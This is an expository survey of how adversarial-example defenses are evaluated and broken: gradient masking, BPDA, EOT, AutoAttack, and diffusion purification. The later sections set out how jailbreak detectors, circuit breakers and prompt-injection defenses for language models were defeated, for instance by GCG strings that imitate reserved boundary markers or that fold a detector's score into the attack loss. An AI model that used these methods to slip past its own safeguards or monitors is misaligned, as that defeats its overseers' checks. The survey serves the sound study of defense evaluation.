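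The second result is worse than it looks because adding k-Winners-Take-All destroyed the robustness that adversarial training provides on its own. Adversarial training alone is one of the few defenses that held up in these studies, and Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' version at about the same limit. If the attack that supplies the training examples fails because the loss is jagged, the network never learns to resist a better attack.

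The fix for zero gradients doesn't carry over to this defense. Croce and Hein developed a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the logits. It did best on average in their tests, but they warn that it can do poorly on discontinuous classifiers, such as k-Winners-Take-All. An attacker who had learned from the linear classifier to change the loss would still have needed to work out that this defense has a different problem.

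A common check for gradient masking is to run an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients and see whether it beats PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applies this check to kernel methods, which classify a picture by its similarity to training examples. Its gradient-free attack, SPSA, estimates slopes by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby points. PGD did better on every model except one with a Laplace kernel, which the paper lists as a case of gradient masking. That finding is convincing because SPSA succeeded more with less information. PGD's better results on the other models are weaker evidence that those models don't mask gradients. SPSA averaged only 16 random samples for most models and 32 for one type, while the attack that broke k-Winners-Take-All averaged 20,000, so SPSA may have lost because it was a poor attack.

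### A gradient of the wrong quantity

In the cases so far, PGD failed to raise its loss. PGD can also maximize its loss and still fail to beat the defense. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimizer can produce an image that the defense catches.

Their clearest example is a detector that Roth and colleagues proposed in "The Odds are Odd". The idea is that adversarial pictures are fragile, so adding random noise should upset their logits more than it upsets those of ordinary pictures. Let $c$ be the class that the model predicts and $i$ some other class. The detector compares the difference $z_i - z_c$ with and without noise $\delta$, averaged over many draws of the noise:

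$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(z_i(x+\delta) - z_c(x+\delta)) - (z_i(x) - z_c(x))\big]$$

It rejects the picture if this score is above a threshold for any class $i$. The second difference doesn't depend on the noise, so it can come out of the average, and the score splits into two terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z_i(x+\delta) - z_c(x+\delta)\big]}_{s_1} \;+\; \underbrace{z_c(x) - z_i(x)}_{s_2}$$

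The term $s_1$ is large if noise tends to change the prediction to class $i$. The term $s_2$ is large if the model is very confident in class $c$ without noise. An attacker has to keep their sum small to evade the detector.

PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has flipped, so the model misclassifies the resulting images with abnormally high confidence. This makes $s_2$ large, and the detector catches them. Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack (C&W) searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Its images lie just across the boundary between two classes, so $s_2$ is close to zero. But a little noise pushes them back across the boundary, which makes $s_1$ large, so the detector catches them too.

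Because their defense was random, Roth and colleagues also tested PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many draws of the noise. The resulting images stay misclassified when noise is added, which lowers $s_1$. But the attack still maximized the loss, and $s_2$ stayed abnormally high.

Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose the threshold is 4:

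| Picture | $s_2$, confidence without noise | $s_1$, effect of noise | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 8 | −7 | 1 | Accepted |
| PGD | 40 | −15 | 25 | Rejected |
| C&W | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | Rejected |
| PGD with EOT | 40 | −30 | 10 | Rejected |
| Logits matched to an ordinary picture, with EOT | 8 | −7 | 1 | Accepted |

The last row is the attack that worked. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary picture $x_t$ from a different class and used PGD to make the logits of the adversarial picture resemble it:

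$$\text{minimize } \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

A picture with ordinary logits has ordinary confidence, so $s_2$ is no longer suspicious. Roth and colleagues had claimed a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. Matching the logits fooled the classifier every time and cut detection to 17%. A more elaborate version with ten kinds of noise detected only 10%, because each extra test can raise false alarms and the designers had to loosen the thresholds to compensate. When Tramèr and colleagues applied EOT to the new objective, detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flags clean pictures.

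The unsuccessful attacks in the table included an attempt at adaptation. Adding EOT addressed the defense's randomness, the easiest part to recognize, but left the objective unchanged. Logit matching also has limits. Adversarial training makes it hard to match one image's logits to another's, and Tramèr and colleagues expect that their attack would probably fail against a detector built on an adversarially trained classifier. They leave open whether a different attack would succeed.

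JBShield, a recent jailbreak detector, failed in a similar way. It examines a language model's internal activity for signs of a harmful request and signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both scores are above their thresholds. The JBShield paper reported a 0% attack success rate in some settings, including against its own versions of GCG, with the objective altered to lower the harmfulness score and raise the jailbreak score. Raising the jailbreak score does not help an attack evade a detector that flags a prompt only when both scores are high.

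In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) tried three versions of the objective, each designed to fix the previous one's failure. The final version kept the harmfulness score below its threshold and let the jailbreak score stay high. On Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations and 53.4% in the best one. Derya and Sunar then proposed a detector that checks several layers of the model for consistency. Their best attack on it, with full white-box knowledge, succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. Since they designed both the defense and the attack, others may find a stronger attack.

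### Parts with no usable gradient

Some defenses obfuscate their gradients by including a step that has no useful derivative or that changes at random each time. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models that the defense papers had set. The other two used adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their claims.

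Rounding is a simple example of a step without a useful derivative. Suppose a preprocessor $g$ rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero. But a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise the first pixel to 0.551, which becomes 0.6. The classifier's input can therefore change a good deal, but the gradient PGD uses doesn't reflect this.

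The standard remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defense forwards, and uses a smooth stand-in for the awkward step only when computing the gradient. If $g(x)$ is close to $x$, the stand-in can be "no change at all", which gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

In the rounding example, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded picture and applies it to the unrounded one. If the gradient points toward a brighter pixel, the attacker raises the pixel from 0.52 until it passes 0.55, and the rounded value jumps. Each step is only roughly right, so BPDA often needs more steps. The real defense has to stay in the forward pass, because otherwise the attack targets a different pipeline from the one being defended. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both passes, the attack failed completely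 on one defense and was many times less effective on another.

BPDA explains why images made on a different model did more damage to thermometer encoding than the defenders' own white-box attack did. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel's brightness into a row of on-off values. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, the defense kept 80% accuracy under an attack that its designers had built for on-off inputs. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to replace the encoding's abrupt steps with ramps on the backward pass, which cut accuracy to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone.

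The attacker's problem with a random defense is that the gradient for one random draw may be useless for the next. EOT has the attacker average over $n$ draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(F_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(F_{r_j}(x), y)$$

Xie and colleagues' defense rescales each picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels across, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers attacked a small, fixed set of these and reported 32.8% accuracy, dismissing an attack over many more as computationally impossible. According to Athalye and colleagues, the designers' attack overfitted to the fixed set, so it didn't work on other combinations. EOT draws new combinations at each step,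 so it doesn't have to go through them all. It reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a picture as broken only if the defense got it wrong ten times out of ten. Averaging over ten draws per step was enough to break another randomized defense.

A third problem is that gradients can vanish or explode as they pass back through a very long computation. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace each input with a more typical-looking picture before classifying it. Its designers thought this problem made it impractical to attack the whole pipeline, and they claimed 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid sending the gradient through the generative model and cut accuracy to 9%.

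### Later defenses

These techniques were well known by 2024, but researchers kept proposing defenses without applying them properly. One such defense, "Ensemble everything everywhere", combines predictions from several layers of a network on noisy versions of a picture at several resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the randomness and the ensembling together caused severe gradient masking. Standard adaptive techniques reduced the defense's accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. An earlier version of their report overstated the damage because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the limit.

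Privacy research has run into the same problem. A model inversion attack tries to reconstruct private training data from a trained model, often by following gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that researchers had tested defenses that change those gradients with fixed attacks and settings. Attacks with simple adaptive changes recovered substantially more private information.

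Circuit breakers are a defense that retrains a language model to divert its internal representations when it begins to produce harmful content. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) tested the defense with, among other attacks, a white-box attack on the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text inside the model. The attacker adjusts these numbers directly and doesn't need to find text that produces them. This is the closest equivalent to PGD on pixels for language models. The attacker has to run the model themselves, so the attack threatens open-weight models rather than commercial services.

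Later in 2024, Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to that attack. According to Derya and Sunar, the changed attack had a 100% success rate on both models the designers had released. The attacker had no more access than in the original test. The original result was also suspicious for the same reason as 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5. An attacker who can move the embeddings any distance should nearly always find values that work, so a low success rate suggests a problem with the attack.

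The most instructive recent results come from Räber and colleagues' attacks on compression defenses, where two of the compression models behaved in opposite ways. Hyperprior is a learned compression model that aims to keep the decompressed picture close to the original. CRDR is one of the models with a realism setting, and at the high setting it fills in plausible details that the compression removed. The table gives the accuracy in percent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a limit of 4/255 and with ten steps:

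| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.73 | 61.72 |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 48.76 | 59.80 |
| PGD through the whole pipeline | 78.84 | 35.88 |
| BPDA, with "no change" as the stand-in | 10.94 | 56.36 |
| BPDA, with a network trained to imitate the compression | 0.98 | 47.62 |

White-box PGD through the compression model Hyperprior did not reduce accuracy, while an attack that left the compression out reduced it by 30 percentage points. Räber and colleagues confirmed gradient masking by replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers. After 400 steps at a perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy was 79.18% with the real gradient and 78.74% with the random one, so the real gradient was no more useful than noise. BPDA with a trained stand-in for the compression broke the defense almost completely.

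With CRDR, the true gradient beat both versions of BPDA, as expected if the gradient were mostly sound. Attacking through the same compression model at a different realism setting lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 34.5%. Running PGD for longer lowered it much more. On a sample of 5,000 images, accuracy was 36.1% after 10 steps, 23.3% after 50, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. It had nearly stopped falling by then, so more steps of the same attack probably wouldn't lower it much further. At the low-realism setting, the same 400-step attack reduced accuracy to 7.7%.

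Räber and colleagues make a reasonable case that realism itself makes the defense harder to attack, and that gradient masking does not explain the difference. At larger perturbation limits, the 400-step attack brought accuracy close to zero (1.3% at 16/255), as it should if the gradients work. The loss around attacked pictures was about six times as variable with CRDR as with the bare classifier, but it was no more variable at high realism than at low, so this variability can't explain the extra accuracy at high realism.

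The bumpiness does suggest some masking at both settings, however. All but one of their attacks used the cross-entropy loss, and none averaged gradients over nearby points, the step that broke k-Winners-Take-All. The 19.2% is therefore an upper bound, and there is not yet much reason to think the true accuracy is close to it. It is also lower than the accuracy from adversarial training. In Yu, Xu and colleagues' comparison, an adversarially trained network with about the same clean accuracy kept 29.2% on ImageNet at the same limit, under a much larger set of attacks. Compression has the advantage of not requiring the classifier to be retrained, but when Räber and colleagues added CRDR to classifiers that were already robust, accuracy under attack fell for every one they tried.

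## Does an attack from a library, or one that broke an earlier defense, count as adaptive?

An attack made entirely from published parts is adaptive if the tester chose, combined or tuned those parts based on how the defense works. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they studied with techniques that were already well known, so they concluded that earlier evaluations had failed because of poor method.

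### What a library supplies

Foolbox and CleverHans are software libraries of ready-made attacks. A tester supplies a model and some pictures, picks an attack, and gets back altered pictures. Each attack has settings, such as the size and number of its steps, and the library uses default values for any the tester doesn't set.

An attack's default settings tend to suit the models it was developed on. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, note that researchers commonly test new attacks on the public models from just two defense papers, both of which use adversarial training. Some attacks may already be overfitted to these models, and on one of them the best attack beat the second best by only 0.03 percentage points. A step size that works well on these models may be a poor choice for a network whose loss has a different shape.

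### Ensemble Diversity and the cost of default settings

Pang and colleagues' Ensemble Diversity defense trains several networks together and combines their predictions. An extra term in the training loss rewards the networks for spreading their probabilities differently over the wrong classes, which should make it harder to fool all of them with one small change to the input. The defense has no preprocessor, detector or randomness. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in it that would mask gradients, so they expected standard gradient attacks to work.

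The designers had run many standard attacks and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.01. Two of their other results looked odd. At a limit of 0.02, the defense was more accurate than a leading adversarially trained model (30.4% against 27.8%). An attack called BIM also tended to do more damage than PGD, although the only difference is that BIM starts from the original picture and PGD from a random point nearby.

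The designers had run both attacks for ten steps, each a tenth of the limit. A pixel that starts at its original value can then reach the limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction. If PGD's random start puts the pixel at the lower limit, ten steps up only return it to its original value. This may be why BIM did better than PGD. With steps three times as large, a pixel can cross the allowed range in seven steps.

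Tramèr and colleagues started from the designers' own code and trained networks, and made one change after another:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None (the designers' result) | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts on each picture | 7% |
| A different attack, B&B, on the pictures that remained | 5% |
| B&B repeated a few times | 0% |

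Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, which suggests it had converged. The Brendel and Bethge attack (B&B) works in the opposite direction from PGD. It starts from an image the model already misclassifies but that lies far outside the limit, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels towards the original.

To make these changes, Tramèr and colleagues had to watch how the attack behaved on this particular defense and adjust it until it stopped improving, but they needed no insight into diversity. That is about the least an attacker can do and still count as adapting to a defense. These changes accounted for 41 of the 48 points, before the team added a second attack.

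BIM, PGD and MIM, which adds momentum to BIM's steps, all follow the gradient of the same loss outwards from roughly the same place, so if one gets stuck, the others probably will too. The original evaluation was therefore less thorough than its long list of attacks made it look. Adding an attack lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy only if it fools the model on images that the other attacks didn't. B&B did this because it searches differently.

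### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is an attempt to take the choice of settings out of the tester's hands. It runs four attacks in order, each on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
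4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes to square patches and keeps the ones that help.

The difference of logits ratio is Croce and Hein's loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. If $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, it is

$$L_{\text{DLR}}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

With logits of 4, 2 and 1 and the first class correct, the loss is $-2/3$. If a defense multiplies every logit by 100, the loss is still $-2/3$, so the attack can continue where one using cross-entropy would stall.

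AutoAttack alone is not an adaptive attack, because it runs the same four attacks against every defense. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built a public leaderboard, RobustBench, around it. The leaderboard fixes the perturbation limits (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet in the $\ell_\infty$ norm), and its maintainers run the evaluation themselves. They found that AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for almost every model they tried, which makes it a much better default than ten steps of PGD.

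To keep the ranking reliable, RobustBench excluded three kinds of defense when it launched:

- classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that round their inputs
- classifiers that make random choices
- classifiers that run an optimization loop each time they classify a picture

The maintainers reasoned that such defenses often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test worked across all of them. They preferred a reliable leaderboard to an open one. Their restrictions exclude most of the obfuscated-gradient defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018, so AutoAttack's good record on RobustBench is little evidence of how well it would work against those defenses.

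RobustBench invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks even on the defenses it accepts, and it lists the lowest accuracy anyone has achieved. The entry for a k-Winners-Take-All model, which meets all three conditions, shows why. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4% accuracy for the model. AutoAttack cut this to 18.5%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop. The maintainers took this as a sign of masked gradients and ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, which lowered accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. The warning means that an adaptive attack may be needed, but it doesn't identify which attack to use.

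### How far AutoAttack and tailored attacks differ

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, looked at nine defenses of the kind that RobustBench excludes. (The "adaptive" in their title describes the defenses, which adjust the picture or the model afresh for each input.) They chose a separate attack for each. Five of the results, all on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, show how much the best choice varied:

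| Defense | Reported accuracy | Under the chosen attack | Classifier without the defense | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues (SODEF) | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | Auto-PGD on the classifier without the defense |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | Auto-PGD with BPDA and EOT |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | Auto-PGD with BPDA, averaging gradients over the defense's intermediate pictures |
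| Yoon and colleagues | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | Auto-PGD with exact gradients and EOT |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | RayS, which sees only the label |

The last row is a library attack, RayS, that its users chose to suit the defense. Alfarra and colleagues' defense adjusts each picture to make the classifier more confident in the label it already assigns. This flattens the loss and disrupts any attack that relies on scores, but it almost never changes the label. An attack that uses only labels should therefore do as well as if the defense were absent, and RayS did. RayS needs less access than PGD and nobody had to modify it, but choosing it depended on knowing how the defense works.

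Croce, Gowal and colleagues compared AutoAttack with a stronger attack of their own on two of the nine defenses. On SODEF, accuracy was 60.9% under AutoAttack and 52.2% under their attack. On Mao and colleagues' defense, the figures were 67.0% and 58.4%. Both gaps are close to nine points, but they have different causes.

In both cases, the tester had run AutoAttack on the classifier without its defense and then fed the resulting pictures to the defended model. By default, AutoAttack returns the original picture when it finds no adversarial example. SODEF's underlying classifier is robust on 53.9% of pictures, so more than half of the pictures fed to SODEF were unaltered. Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead kept the altered pictures that came closest to fooling the classifier, and some of these fooled SODEF. Their attack still did not account for SODEF's extra layer, so the whole gap between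 the two results comes from using AutoAttack properly.

For Mao and colleagues' defense, keeping the near misses (with a somewhat different PGD attack) lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 63.9%. Attacking the full defense with BPDA and EOT lowered it to 58.4%. Roughly a third of the total drop came from the near misses and two thirds from adapting the attack. Croce, Gowal and colleagues ran the defense on smaller batches than its designers had used, which may have weakened it, though its accuracy under the transferred attacks was almost the same as in the original paper.

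### Attacks that broke an earlier defense

Designers often test a new defense with the attack that broke a similar, older one. Tramèr and colleagues found this repeatedly in the papers they studied, which called such attacks adaptive without considering how they had to change for the new defense. These attacks were adaptive against the older defense, which doesn't make them adaptive against the new one.

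ME-Net is a good example because its designers tested it carefully. The defense randomly deletes a large share of an image's pixels and fills them in with a matrix-estimation method that exploits the regular structure of images. The filling-in step has no useful gradient, so the designers used BPDA, the technique that had broken other preprocessing defenses. They also tried two attacks of their own. One found a change that worked on the reconstructed image and applied it to the original, and the other restricted the gradient to broad patterns in the image. Both were significantly less effective than PGD with BPDA, which suggests they were poorly suited to the defense.

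The designers dealt with the randomness by restarting the attack several times, but each gradient still came from a single random deletion. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 deletions at each step instead:

| ME-Net on CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | BPDA only | BPDA with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

The same attack left 13% accuracy on a version of ME-Net that uses a different reconstruction method. Adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network more than 40%, so adding ME-Net made the network less robust. This is probably because the attack used in training was too weak, as with k-Winners-Take-All.

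BPDA's approximation that preprocessing leaves the image unchanged was also doubtful here, because one of the reconstruction methods left the deleted pixels mostly unrestored. Tramèr and colleagues tried a more accurate version that applied BPDA only to the reconstruction, but it did slightly worse. They then attacked the ordinarily trained classifier with the preprocessing removed, and could not get its accuracy below 10%. A better attack on the full defense would therefore probably have gained little.

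Reusing a technique where it isn't needed can also weaken an evaluation. Yoon and colleagues had tested their defense with BPDA, although an attacker could compute exact gradients through the defense. Switching to exact gradients and using more averaging lowered the defense's accuracy from 69.7% to 33.7%.

### SABRE and faults in the attack code

SABRE, a defense accepted at a leading computer security conference in 2024, contained the same mistake. It filters a picture before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) noticed that the SABRE paper claimed about 93% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, which is enough to turn every picture gray. On a set of speech commands, the defended model scored higher under 20 steps of PGD (95.7%) than without an attack (83.6%).

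The SABRE paper describes the defense as fully differentiable, but its evaluation code wrapped the filter in BPDA anyway, which replaced the true gradient with a worse one. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a limit of 8/255. Accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell to 0% once he also raised the number of steps from 7 to 100.

The designers accepted this result and released new code, and then did so twice more. Each version failed for a different reason:

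- The second version rounded the pixels, using a hand-written rounding function whose gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. Carlini put BPDA back for that one step. On CIFAR-10 the attack then succeeded every time, though on a model he had trained himself with the designers' code.
- The third version rounded inputs to a few levels inside the denoising network, which made the gradient zero and gave an apparent accuracy of 90%. Carlini skipped the rounding while generating the attack and restored it for the test. Accuracy on the designers' own model fell to 0%.
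- The fourth version removed the rounding. PGD now raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

BPDA was therefore the right tool only for the second version. Reading the code led to the right choice in both cases, which no fixed rule about when to use BPDA would have done.

Carlini prints the designers' reply in full. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several attacks for each input, and considered attacks designed against SABRE outside the scope of their paper. Their definition describes AutoAttack quite well, which shows how easily a standard set of attacks can be confused with an adaptive attack. Carlini objects that the paper never stated this definition and that its claim of robustness to adaptive attacks misleads readers who know the usual definition.

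The designers said they had used BPDA only to make sure the code was differentiable whatever its details. They attributed the higher accuracy under attack to SABRE filtering noisier inputs more strongly. They agreed that adversarial examples must exist in theory at the limit of 0.5, but said this doesn't guarantee that any attack will find them. That is true, but it also means that the 93% accuracy measures how often the attack failed and can't support a claim about the defense.

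### Wrong gradients in diffusion purification

Similar faults can persist for years when attacking a defense takes a lot of computing resources. Diffusion purification adds random noise to a picture and then removes it in many small steps, using a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned picture. Computing an exact gradient requires working back through every denoising step, and storing the intermediate results takes more memory than most researchers have.

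The original evaluation of DiffPure, the best-known defense of this kind, approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards instead of storing the steps. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this because the result depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. *ADBM* (2024) also considers the adjoint attack flawed and argues that the methods that replaced it were still insufficient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) stops using AutoAttack for these defenses and instead uses PGD with EOT and exact gradients, recomputing intermediate results when needed (checkpointing).

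In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) report that the existing checkpointing code was faulty too. In some cases, rounding made the forward and backward passes run the diffusion model at slightly different time steps. Other code ignored one of the routes by which the input affects the output. With the corrected gradients, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a previously reported 62.1% to 48.0%, even though they ran the attack for only 10 steps and earlier work had used up to 100.

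The worst case was MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. An attacker can therefore influence the result only through the guidance. Computing the guidance's gradient requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. The original evaluation missed this gradient and reported 92.7% accuracy. With the gradient restored, accuracy was 25.8% when the defense took a majority vote over 128 purified copies, and 2.7% when a single wrong copy counted as a success for the attacker. Counting a single wrong copy favors the attacker, but a majority vote makes the attack harder, so lenient scoring can't explain the fall to 25.8%.

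These corrections also bear on whether diffusion purification needs specially designed attacks. *DiffAttack* (2023) argues that AutoAttack fails on it because of vanishing or exploding gradients, memory cost and randomness, and adds a new loss to steer the denoising steps. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging over all the random draws produces an ineffective gradient. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues reran both with corrected gradients and compared them with AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a majority vote over ten copies:

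| Attack, with corrected gradients | DiffPure | GDMP, a guided version |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 39.5% | 16.8% |
| DiffAttack | 39.5% | 14.5% |
| DiffHammer | 38.3% | 25.4% |

On ImageNet, AutoAttack beat DiffAttack by 9.4 points. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the tailored attacks add nothing and can be counterproductive. The majority-vote results mostly support this. But when an attack needed only one of ten copies to be misclassified, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 10.2%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 17.2%. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to random variation, but 18 of 256 pictures seems like a lot to attribute to chance. Wang and colleagues designed DiffHammer for an adversary who can resubmit a picture until it gets through, and it may still have an advantage in that setting.

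Even an attack with better gradients needs to be checked for convergence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) uses exact gradients and averages over the noise to attack purifiers that protect AI agents reading web pages. Continuing the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by only 2.5 points, but another's by 15. The test used only 20 pages, so the larger drop could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 30 points. It still suggests that the main attack stopped too early on that purifier, as happened with Ensemble Diversity.

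### When a plain attack is the right one

The diffusion results suggest that a tester can also adapt too much. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with an attack as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent and adding complications only when that fails, because a simple attack is easier to diagnose.

Tramèr and colleagues followed this advice with EMPIR, a defense that takes a majority vote of three networks, two of which store their numbers at very low precision. They averaged the networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss. They knew that this objective, like the summed losses on AuxBlocks, was a poor match for a majority vote, but they tried it before building anything better. The attack cut accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031. The designers had reported 13.5% at a limit more than three times as large. The designers' code already handled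 the low-precision layers with a BPDA-style gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues only had to attack the whole ensemble properly.

PGD or AutoAttack is also a reasonable first attack when a defense changes only the network's training. Such a network usually has ordinary gradients and a deterministic output, and AutoAttack's record on RobustBench comes mostly from such models. The exceptions are defenses whose training gives the network unusual outputs, such as the Max-Mahalanobis defense.

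Two testers could therefore run the same code on the same defense, one because it is the default attack and the other after checking that nothing in the defense would obstruct it. Only the second has made an adaptive attack under the 2018 definition. Both measure the same accuracy, but the second tester has given readers a reason to think that it is a tight upper bound on the defense's robustness.

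### GCG without modification

For language models, the usual off-the-shelf attack is GCG, a gradient-based search for a string to add to a prompt. According to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), most evaluations run no search at all and use a fixed list of known injections.

In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested two defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, against GCG with and without changes to the attack. Both defenses retrain a language model to follow the user's instruction and ignore any instructions in the data it is processing. They separate the user's instruction from the data with reserved symbols, which they strip out of untrusted text. The defenses' designers had reported that GCG succeeded 4% of the time against StruQ and 0% against SecAlign, mostly in tests with a single injected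 instruction to print a fixed phrase.

Jia and colleagues tested the released models, both built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a variety of injected tasks. For the adapted version of GCG, they had the injected text imitate the boundary markers. The table shows the average score on the injected task, where 1 means that the attacker always gets the intended answer:

| Defense and test set | GCG unmodified | GCG adapted |
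|---|---|---|
| StruQ, seven language tasks | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| StruQ, multiple-choice questions | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign, seven language tasks | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| SecAlign, multiple-choice questions | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Adaptation helped in every row, but the unmodified attack in the first column already accounts for most of the gap from the original claims. The designers' results were too optimistic mainly because they tested so few injected tasks. The samples are small, with 50 cases for the language tasks and 25 for the questions, so the increase from 0.72 to 0.88 represents four questions.

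Jia and colleagues also adapted a hand-written attack in the same way. The adapted version did slightly better against StruQ and slightly worse against SecAlign. They suspect the adapted text was harder for the model to process because it was about twice as long.

Attention Tracker is a detector that computes a score from the model's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the text influence its output. To attack it, Jia and colleagues needed to change GCG's objective. They added the detector's score to GCG's loss, so that the search had to both evade the detector and make the model carry out the injected task. On the seven language tasks, the detector had caught every injection made with the hand-written attack. It missed 66% of those made with the new objective, and 96% when the search could also reword the injected instruction. Every injection that got past the detector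 also worked on the model.

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) shows that unmodified GCG can miss many attacks that work. GCG succeeded 6% of the time on a SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while an attack that also uses copies of the model saved during training reached up to 96% on SecAlign models. Extra computation could explain some of the difference, but in a smaller test with equal budgets, GCG succeeded on 3 of 20 cases and the new attack on 16.

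Few real attackers would have those saved copies, so this is a stronger threat model than SecAlign's. Still, the attack finds strings that work on the finished model, which GCG failed to do even with full access to that model's weights. Anyone who had those strings could use them.

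## What does an attack test if it ignores the defense or was made on another model?

A tester can make adversarial images without attacking the defended model. In an oblivious attack, the tester computes gradients on the bare classifier $f$ and then runs the images through the whole pipeline $F$. In a transfer attack, the tester makes the images on a different network, with its own weights, and tries them on $F$. Papers sometimes call either attack white-box because the tester had all the weights of the network that supplied the gradients.

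Both attacks give a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, since any allowed picture that $F$ gets wrong is a real failure. But the bound can be very loose. Suppose a defense mirrors every picture left to right before classifying it. Take the linear classifier from the underflow example, with 3,072 weights of 2.28 or −2.28, and suppose the logit gap is 200 for both the original picture and its mirror image. On the bare classifier, changes of 8/255 can lower the gap by 219.7 and flip the label. The defense mirrors those changes along with the picture, so each one is multiplied by the weight for the opposite position. If the signs of the weights on the two sides are unrelated, the effects mostly cancel, and the gap typically moves by only about 6.

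The defended model easily withstands the oblivious attack, even though the defense adds no robustness. An attacker who knows about the mirroring can mirror the changes in advance and get the full 219.7 back.

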